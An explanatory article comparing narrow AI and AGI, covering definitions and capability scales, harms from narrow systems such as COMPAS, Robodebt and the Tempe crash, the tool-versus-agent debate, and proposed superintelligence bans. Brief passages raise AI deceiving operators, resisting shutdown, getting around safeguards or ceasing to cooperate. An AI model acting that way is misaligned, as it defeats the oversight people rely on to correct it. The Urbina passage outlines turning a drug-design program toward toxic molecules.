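# Narrow AI, General AI and the Public Fear of Artificial Intelligence

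## What narrow AI and general AI mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with machines that do things people do by thinking, such as playing chess, translating a letter or planning a route. Researchers and journalists commonly sort these machines into two kinds. Narrow AI does one task or a few related tasks, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a human. Many people regard narrow AI as a harmless tool and AGI as a possible danger to humanity, and much of the public argument about AI rests on that contrast.

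Narrow and general AI were easy to tell apart as long as every working system was narrow. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes letters, explains tax rules and corrects computer programs. That range of tasks is far too wide for a narrow system, but researchers disagree about whether any chatbot is general.

### The vocabulary

A *narrow AI* is a system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *From So Simple a Beginning* (Shadbolt, 2022) reports that it evaluated between 100 and 200 million positions a second, but that the insight and effort that went into it proved hard to apply to any other task. A system can also cover many subjects and still be narrow. Watson, another IBM program, beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in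 2011 with answers on almost any topic. IBM then tried to turn it into a physician but, according to Shadbolt, ended up with assistants for routine work.

Definitions of *AGI* vary, but a clear case would be a single system that could do an accountant's desk work one month and a biologist's the next, learning each job about as fast as a capable new employee. A *superintelligence* would far exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, from chemistry to negotiation. No such system exists. Some writers blur the two terms. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions of AGI, including one that reserves the term for a machine better than the smartest humans at all cognitive skills.

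People already use general-purpose models and AI agents. A *general-purpose model* can do many tasks without being rebuilt for each one. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. It is a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running programs or sending messages. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, takes a request to change software, plans the work, edits the files and runs the tests.

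### Where the terms come from

"Weak" and "strong" AI are older than any of these terms. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) defined weak AI as the claim that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and strong AI as the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. The distinction originally had nothing to do with how many tasks a program can do. Searle had no objection to weak AI. To argue against strong AI, he imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers that are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he does just what a computer does when it runs a program,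 Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics answered that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese even if the man does not. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

Whoever is right, Searle's argument does not affect whether a system counts as AGI. That depends on how good the system's answers are, and Searle grants from the start that the answers in his example are as good as a native speaker's. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, accordingly leaves consciousness out of its definition, though machines in fiction are usually conscious.

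The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would make a confrontation between evenly matched powers unstable, because each would feel pressure to arm first. He used the phrase for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and that could serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

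The term spread by another route. According to Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for roughly what people now call AGI, and "narrow AI" for its opposite. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were then editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities, and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Goertzel asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to about 2002. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, gives the year as 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper.

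Goertzel objected to the term "strong AI" because Searle had already given it another meaning, and because its natural opposite, "weak AI", is an odd name for Deep Blue, which Goertzel calls "a rather strong chess player". "Narrow" avoids the second problem because it describes only the range of what a system can do, so a narrow system can still be the best in the world within that range.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that researchers adopted the term "general" because they thought work on single tasks such as chess had lost sight of the field's original aim, a broadly capable machine. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the term as a pejorative for everyone else's research, and points out that much of the "narrow" work later helped the field advance. Definitions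 of general AI have also narrowed over time. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that could read Shakespeare and also grease a car. When robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, Mitchell says, the common definitions shrank to cognitive tasks, and then to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

### Breadth, performance and freedom to act

Popular discussions of "general AI" tend to conflate three properties: how many kinds of task a system can do, how well it does them, and how much it does without a human deciding each step. OpenAI's charter includes all three when it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By that definition, a chatbot that answered every question perfectly, but only when asked, would not be AGI.

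Morris and colleagues rate AI systems separately on performance and breadth. Their grid has six levels of performance and two of breadth, narrow and general. Its examples date from 2023.

| Level of performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Calculator software | Online services that farm tasks out to people |
| 1: Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human) | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
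| 2: Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) | Siri, Watson | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert (90th percentile) | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Virtuoso (99th percentile) | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman (better than every human) | The protein program AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish | Superintelligence, not yet achieved |

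The percentiles refer to people who have the skill, so a system that writes English is compared with adults fluent in English. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on *most* tasks. ChatGPT wrote short essays at the competent level in 2023, but its weaker mathematics and factual accuracy kept it at "emerging" overall. Morris and colleagues think that "competent AGI" comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI. They did not settle which tasks count or how many a system must pass, so the grid is more useful for stating a claim about AGI than for testing one. The grid also sorts systems into only two columns, narrow and general, though generality may be a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grade generality in steps.

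The same DeepMind paper has a separate scale for autonomy, based on how people use a system. Its six levels are no AI, AI as a tool, AI as a consultant, AI as a collaborator, AI as an expert, and AI as a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues expected the last level to become likely only with virtuoso AGI or superintelligence, because an agent, as they use the term, does what its users want without constant oversight and turns to humans when it should.

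Developers did not wait for that. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the role left to the user. At its top level, the user can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The paper places two existing systems there: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which carries out research projects. Both run on language models of a generation that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel still rate as "emerging" on DeepMind's grid. DeepMind's scale describes when full autonomy would work well, while the later one measures how much autonomy a developer has handed over, which can be a great deal even if the system is mediocre.

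### A score out of one hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) later proposes the missing test. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists based on a century of ability tests, and its tests are adapted from the kinds that psychologists give to people. It excludes physical skills. An AI can score up to 10 points on each of ten abilities, and a total of 100 means it is an AGI.

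| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing what it learned from recent experience, a combination seen in almost no healthy person. The total also hides how much a single gap can matter. A system with no lasting memory could still score 90, even though it would do very badly as an employee. Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by giving no total. They propose ten faculties of their own, including attention, metacognition (a system's grasp of its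 own thinking) and social cognition. For each faculty, they would report the share of a human sample that the system outperforms.

The three schemes compare machines with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues use adults skilled at the task, Hendrycks and colleagues a well-educated adult, and Burnell and colleagues a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The same system could therefore pass when compared with the last group and fail when compared with the first.

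### Five systems on the three scales

| System | Breadth | Performance | Freedom to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess engine | One game | Above every human | Returns a move on request |
| AlphaFold, a protein-structure predictor | One scientific problem | Above every human | Returns a structure on request |
| A fully self-driving car | Driving | Virtuoso or superhuman | Makes a whole trip through traffic without a driver |
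| ChatGPT, a chatbot | Very many non-physical tasks | Uneven | Mostly replies when a user writes |
| Devin, an AI agent | Software work, on top of a general-purpose model | Uneven | Plans and acts over many steps, with human approval at risky points |

Stockfish and AlphaFold are clear examples of narrow AI. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists, and does nothing else. Morris and colleagues list protein-folding research high on their autonomy scale, under "AI as an expert", which seems too high. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines autonomy as the ability to carry out long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing human supervision, which AlphaFold almost entirely lacks.

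A car that needs no driver under any conditions is highly autonomous, but it is still narrow AI. Morris and colleagues would class it as superhuman narrow AI. They allow that the lower virtuoso level might be enough in theory, but suspect that the public will not accept driverless cars until they drive better than any human.

A chatbot belongs in the general column because the same system can write a poem and a spreadsheet formula without being rebuilt. In 2023 it was at the lowest level for an AI in that column, so a reader who takes "AGI" to mean the competent level would have said that it was not AGI. The old vocabulary fits such systems poorly. Shadbolt's essay, for example, describes GPT-3 as adaptable to a wide range of tasks but still calls AI systems in general "singular task-achieving architectures".

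Agents are even harder to classify as narrow or general. Cognition sells Devin for software engineering, which makes it look narrow, but the underlying model is general, and writing and running software can accomplish most things that a computer can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* puts Devin one step below the top level of autonomy, where the user only approves consequential actions, and warns that users may stop paying attention and approve actions without checking them. Devin's performance also depends on the tools and other software around the model. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, including its tools, but concede that a model then seems more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

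No single score places the best systems of late 2026 on the scale from narrow to general AI. GPT-5's 57 points describe 2025, and developers have released stronger models since. Burnell and colleagues judged in March 2026 that existing tests could not reliably measure the abilities in question, with large gaps for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In September 2026, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) still reported two different gradings of generality, one based on minimum performance across tasks and the other on the number and variety of tasks mastered. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the choice of benchmarks for DeepMind's levels, and any later revision of them, remain linked to DeepMind, which builds the systems being assessed. The computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who treat generality as the deciding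 criterion, declared the leading language models to be AGI as early as 2023, while anyone who requires human-level performance in every faculty can cite a system's weakest one as evidence against calling it AGI.

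## Why narrow AI is thought harmless, and whether it is

Most people who campaign against superintelligence have nothing against AI that does one job. An AI researcher, speaking in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), drew the usual contrast: people want tools that "by definition" we can control, such as tools that cure cancer or eliminate traffic accidents, while the AI companies talk about building superintelligence. A definition can fix how many tasks a system does. It cannot guarantee that anybody controls the system, so the claim that narrow AI is safe needs an argument, which usually runs like this:

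1. A narrow system acts only within its task. A chess engine returns chess moves and nothing else.
2. It makes no plans about the people who run it, so it will not deceive them or stop them from turning it off.
3. Its failures are therefore bounded, and people can switch it off when they notice one.
4. So it cannot take over.

People draw two different conclusions from this: that narrow AI cannot end humanity, and that it does no harm. The premises give the first some support but the second none, because an elevator with a frayed cable also keeps to its task, has no hostile intentions and can be switched off, yet it can still injure its passengers. The first conclusion also assumes that a machine would have to take over to cause a catastrophe.

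### A risk score in court

Many American courts consult a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It turns a questionnaire and a criminal record into scores from 1 to 10. It does nothing else, so it is as narrow as the chess engine Stockfish.

For *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica obtained the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

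The developer, Northpointe, replied that ProPublica had compared the wrong numbers. It argued that a judge sees a score without knowing who will reoffend, so the test should be how often a given score is right. Among defendants COMPAS rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. By that measure, these ratings were nearly equally accurate for both groups.

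Both sides had their figures right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained how that could be in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of those rated risky who go on to reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders whom the program rated low. Then the share of non-reoffenders whom the program wrongly rates as risky equals

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

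| Broward County | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (p) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Reoffended, of those rated risky (v) | 63% | 59% |
| Rated low, of those who reoffended (m) | 28% | 48% |
| Rated risky, of those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |

For Black defendants the formula gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 0.45. Even if v and m were equal in the two groups, the group with the higher p would have more false alarms. So no adjustment to an imperfect program can satisfy both ProPublica and Northpointe as long as the recorded rates of reoffending differ. Those rates depend partly on whom the police arrest. Even when the program is narrow, somebody has to choose which kind of unfairness to accept.

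It is less clear that COMPAS does worse than people would without it. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that volunteers with no training in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as accurately as the program did. The volunteers were right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65%. That is a poor result for an expensive product, but it also suggests that unaided human judgment is not very accurate either.

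The premise that a narrow system acts only within its task is weak here because the court put the software's usual output to a new use. Angwin and colleagues describe Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man who stole a lawnmower and some tools. The lawyers had agreed on a year in the county jail, but the judge saw a high COMPAS score for violent crime and gave him two years in state prison. One of the creators of COMPAS later testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months, saying that he would probably have given that sentence without the score.

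### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. Its central calculation divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the average with what the person had reported each fortnight. If someone was unemployed until December and then earned A$26,000 by the end of June, the average was A$1,000 for every fortnight, so their honest reports of no income looked false and the system calculated a debt. The person then had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from years before.

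Few engineers would call Australia's Robodebt scheme AI, but it is a useful test of whether narrow systems are harmless, because it did one simple task and could not plan. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes reported in 2023 that the scheme was "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

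A caseworker who misunderstands the rules gets some files wrong, but an error in a program affects every file to which the faulty rule applies. The program also makes these mistakes faster. With it, Australia's welfare agency went from about 20,000 interventions a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The failure could not spread beyond Australian welfare recipients, but it affected nearly half a million people.

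Officials could have stopped the scheme on any working day, but that did not help much either. Government lawyers had warned before it began that income averaging did not fit the law, and a tribunal member ruled against the practice in 2017, yet the government gave it up only in November 2019. The ability to switch a system off is reassuring only if the people who control it want to use it, and the people who received the letters had no such control.

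### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched back and forth between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. At each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it never calculated that she was walking into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

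The software identified an impending collision 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid needless emergency braking, Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay for the system to check the hazard or the human operator to take over. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. The operator had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing cause, including its failure to guard against operators becoming complacent while supervising automation.

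The premise about plans holds in this case, since the software had no plans to harm anyone. It still killed someone because its model of human behavior was too crude, and a system better at predicting people would have been safer. The person at the wheel could in principle have switched it off at any time by pressing the brake, but the warning gave her only a fifth of a second to react.

Narrow AI can still be worth building. A 2025 study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis with human driving in the same cities and found that the taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, but a gap that large would be hard to produce by choosing a favorable baseline. A narrow system's safety depends on how well it does its job and who checks it.

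### Could a narrow system help to cause a catastrophe?

Each of those failures had a limit because the machine was connected only to a courtroom, a benefits office or one car. But the satellites and computers that the Soviet Union used to spot missile launches were connected to its nuclear command. On September 26, 1983, they reported one American missile on its way, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that ground radar showed nothing and that he did not trust the new system. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flare of rockets.

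How close this came to war is uncertain. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and Russian officials have since maintained that a retaliatory strike required confirmation from several sources. But the case does show that a system's inability to take over does not mean it cannot end humanity. The warning system had one task and no intentions. The worst it could do was misinform people, but those people had the means to destroy much of the world.

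Twenty years after Petrov disbelieved his computer, during the invasion of Iraq, the crew of an American Patriot air-defense battery believed their system when it classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. With little time to decide, they fired and killed both airmen. Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet. A human check depends on the person having good reasons to doubt the machine, and in combat there may be no time to find any.

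Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, remove even that check. United Nations experts reported in 2021 that one side in Libya's civil war had used drones capable of this, though they did not establish that a drone had killed anyone autonomously. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defense analyst Paul Scharre argued that the danger grows with the number of weapons in use. If a design has a flaw, every copy has it, and opposing forces of these weapons could react to each other in ways that neither side foresaw, faster than commanders could intervene. No such battle has taken place, so the argument rests on analogies such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs helped drive American share prices down and back up within minutes.

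Narrow systems can also make dangerous knowledge easier to obtain. Fabio Urbina and colleagues, at a small drug-discovery company, had a program that proposed new molecules and penalized toxic ones. For a 2022 paper, they reversed the penalty so that it rewarded toxicity. In under six hours, the program produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of the compounds, and making them would be hard. Still, it is hard to call the program harmless by definition when that one change led it to propose chemical weapons.

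### Why it seems ordinary

Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, describes what researchers call the AI effect: once a program can do something, people decide that doing it never took intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. People once considered chess a test of machine thought but came to see it as only calculation, as they did with spam filtering and route planning.

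Gallup reported in January 2025 that nearly all Americans had used at least one of six common kinds of AI product in the past week, such as weather and navigation apps, and that nearly two thirds did not realize they were using AI. If people stop calling every technique AI once it becomes familiar, then "AI" will always refer to what is new and strange, and the contrast between frightening AI and ordinary software will seem to confirm itself. This habit hides failures as well as successes. People rarely think of Robodebt as an AI disaster, because dividing by 26 is such a mundane calculation.

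But when asked, people do not regard every narrow system as harmless. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults what role AI should play in particular jobs. Majorities accepted at least a small role in forecasting the weather (74%), developing new medicines (66%) and identifying suspects in a crime (61%), while 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Accepting a small role shows tolerance more than trust, and about a quarter of respondents did not accept even that in weather forecasting. Many people also fear self-driving cars, which are narrow systems. The American Automobile Association found in early 2025 that only 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving car to carry them, while about six in ten were afraid to ride in one.

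*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, also found that attitudes depend on how AI is used. People are more favorable when AI seems to add to human ability, as in medical diagnosis, and more skeptical when it seems to replace judgment or threaten civil liberties, as in surveillance. Attitudes also depend on the institution behind the system, so trust in a diagnostic program may come partly from trust in the hospital. None of these factors concerns the range of tasks a system can do, but the review cannot show whether people fear general AI more than narrow AI, because AGI was almost absent from the studies.

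Recent polls also don't separate fear of narrow AI from fear of general AI. In one, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 63% of 2,064 American adults surveyed in September 2026 rated the risk that AI will destroy humanity as moderate or higher. The questions concerned AI as a whole, so the result doesn't show how many respondents would have exempted narrow systems such as tumor detectors.

### Tool AI

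Even if narrow AI's record is mixed, its advocates can reply that a machine which only gives advice leaves the decision with people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed this idea in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His example was Google Maps, which displays the best route along with alternatives, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would choose the route and then drive there. Karnofsky suggested that even a very capable AI could work like the map, calculating which action would best serve some goal and explaining the calculation in terms a person can follow, without taking the action itself.

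Karnofsky's tool was a system with great general ability but no freedom to act. Campaigners now often use "tool" to mean a narrow system instead. One example is Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he described tool AI as technology for specific problems, such as curing diseases, and contrasted it with AGI. He asked his audience to raise their hands if they wanted AI to help cure diseases, and then asked who wanted AI that would make humanity obsolete. We can learn little from the show of hands because he offered nothing in between, such as a chatbot that helps with homework.

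In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described a middle ground between narrow and general AI. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a bounded job and a limited budget of time and resources. One service might translate, another might design circuits, and others would help build new services. In his view, these services together could do whatever a single superintelligent agent could do, including improving AI itself, without any one system pursuing its own long-term goals.

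The best-known objection comes from the independent writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents will beat tools because they are more useful and likely to become more intelligent. A tool must wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, and a firm that waits will lose to faster competitors. An agent is likely to become more intelligent because a system that can choose what to look at, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time will learn more than one that passively receives data. So even if every developer began with tools, competition would push them toward agents.

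Gwern has mostly been proved right. A language model that answers questions looks like a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but a programmer can make it an agent by writing a short loop that carries out whatever the model proposes and feeds the result back to it. Coding agents such as Devin work roughly like this, and customers pay for them because the agents do not need approval for every step. The argument also applies to narrow systems such as the Uber test car, which was in effect a route planner connected to a steering wheel.

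The pressure to let AI tools act on their own varies by field, though. AlphaFold still returns a protein structure on request, and no laboratory would gain much by letting it do more. Doctors and judges have legal reasons to sign their own decisions. The objection to tool AI is strongest in fields such as trading, war and software, where speed is rewarded or acting yields information. A defender of tool AI would have to explain how anyone could keep AI in those fields from acting on its own without a law.

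### Banning superintelligence and sparing the tools

Several recent proposals would draw such a line by law. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which soon gathered almost 65,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. An introductory note distinguishes superintelligence from "innovative AI tools", which it describes as possible sources of health and prosperity. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the signatories, said in the institute's *prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that this was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures first.

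A criminal law, unlike a statement, cannot leave its boundaries vague. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Their definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from the start of the month, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include most of what people mean by AGI. By September 23, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the system had to exceed human performance across most domains or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

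AlphaFold does not meet either version of the breadth test. The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI would not apply to most narrow systems either. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

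A further clause, on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", is a problem. Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill, points out in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that it lists six such traits and would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one. The first is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. Since the bill's sponsors have said that current models can automate research, Schlangen concludes that the ban would cover AI already in use. However, Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

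Schlangen is worried about general-purpose models, but the clause could also cover narrow ones. According to Roll Call, the list also includes the capacity to help design chemical or biological weapons, which Urbina's drug-discovery program had after one small change. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* gives the use of AI to create new viruses as one of the sponsors' reasons, without naming a system. In the best-known case, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo, a model trained only on genetic sequences, to make viruses that infect bacteria in 2025. Evo is narrow by any ordinary definition. A law that targets dangerous abilities will therefore sometimes cover narrow systems, including dangerous ones that a law limited to general systems would miss.

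Neither approach would have applied to COMPAS, Robodebt or the car in Tempe. The sponsors did not design the bill for such cases, and it is consistent to ban one danger and leave others to courts, safety boards and privacy law. But these cases mean that a superintelligence ban is no evidence that the systems it does not cover are safe.

The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and it was still in committee in November. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump, who has promised to encourage superintelligence, could then veto it. Casar has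 also suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better ones. That bill would leave the definition of superintelligence for later.

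## Why general AI is contested

People who argue about general AI are often answering different questions. Some dispute whether it is a coherent idea. Others accept the idea but doubt that anyone can build it soon. People also disagree about whether it would be dangerous and whether companies should build it. An answer to one of these questions rarely settles another. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that chatbots will not lead to human-like intelligence and has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He is still trying to build more capable machines at his own company, AMI Labs. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, is also building such systems, though he wants the industry to slow down because people could lose control of them.

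### Is AGI a coherent idea?

LeCun objects to the word "general" itself. In December 2025 he argued publicly with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether even human intelligence is general. LeCun's argument started from the optic nerve, which has about a million fibers. If each is either on or off, the number of possible patterns, N, is 2 to the power of a million, which has 301,030 digits. A simple visual task assigns a yes or a no to every pattern, so there are 2ᴺ such tasks. But describing all the brain's connections would take only around 10¹⁵ bits, so the brain could be wired in at most about 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ ways. LeCun concluded that people can perform only a tiny fraction of all possible visual tasks, and that they seem general to themselves because they cannot imagine the rest.

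Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite system is good at everything, but people can learn an enormous range of things, including many, such as chess, that evolution never prepared them for. LeCun's arithmetic is right, but it doesn't rule out AGI in the usual sense, because a machine as specialized as a human being would still qualify.

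The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more damaging criticism in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay from their newsletter. Nobody could doubt that a nuclear weapon had worked, and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI, because every way of defining it fails:

- Some definitions, such as OpenAI's, refer to the system's effect on the economy. A laboratory cannot test for that. Whether an AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it experiment on patients.
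- Others refer to what goes on inside the system, such as whether it really understands causes. Researchers cannot observe this directly, and they keep building systems that pass the proposed tests without working like a human mind.
- Most refer to test scores. Developers then improve the scores, sometimes without making the system more useful.

Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes that anyone who expects AGI to change everything should name the specific milestone they mean, such as fully automated AI research or AI as adaptable as a human. That is good advice, but it also limits how much criticism of the term proves, because a machine that could automate AI research and get around its safeguards might be dangerous whether or not anybody called it AGI.

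Narayanan and Kapoor also reject superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the long Knight First Amendment Institute essay behind their newsletter, they call the usual conception of it incoherent. They argue that human ability comes from using tools, including AI, and is not fixed by biology, so better AI also raises the human standard that a superintelligence would have to beat. In a later guide to the essay, they predict, for example, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting elections. The blogger Scott Alexander answers that evolution had no reason to bring human forecasting anywhere near its upper limit. Also, if the worry is that an AI might stop cooperating, people cannot rely on that AI as a tool for keeping up with it.

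### Can anyone build it soon?

LeCun's best-known objection is that large language models are too limited to be a viable path to human-like intelligence, a view he expressed at Sciences Po in Paris on September 16, 2026, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text. LeCun's alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, builds an internal representation of its surroundings and predicts how they will change. He thinks a machine needs something like this to understand the physical world.

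Yann LeCun said in Seoul on October 12 that existing AI mostly reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026). These exceptions are important because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. An agent can also do well at a task that its underlying language model does poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that language models are mediocre chess players at best, but that an agent running on one could download a chess engine and beat everybody.

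In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI can learn to handle unusual cases in a job, but often only by doing the job inside real organizations, which he expects to make progress slow. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asks whether more capable systems might instead transfer what they learn in fields with plentiful data to fields where data is hard to collect. The timing of AGI depends heavily on the answer. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has long called worry about superintelligence premature. Researchers' estimates of when superintelligence might arrive differ by decades.

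Even a finished AGI might change the world slowly. Electricity and computers took decades to spread through the economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, because companies have to develop products, train workers and reorganize. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to them, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Logically, that objection seems right. Slow adoption is a reason to expect more time to prepare, but people would still have to use that time.

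### How AI might improve itself

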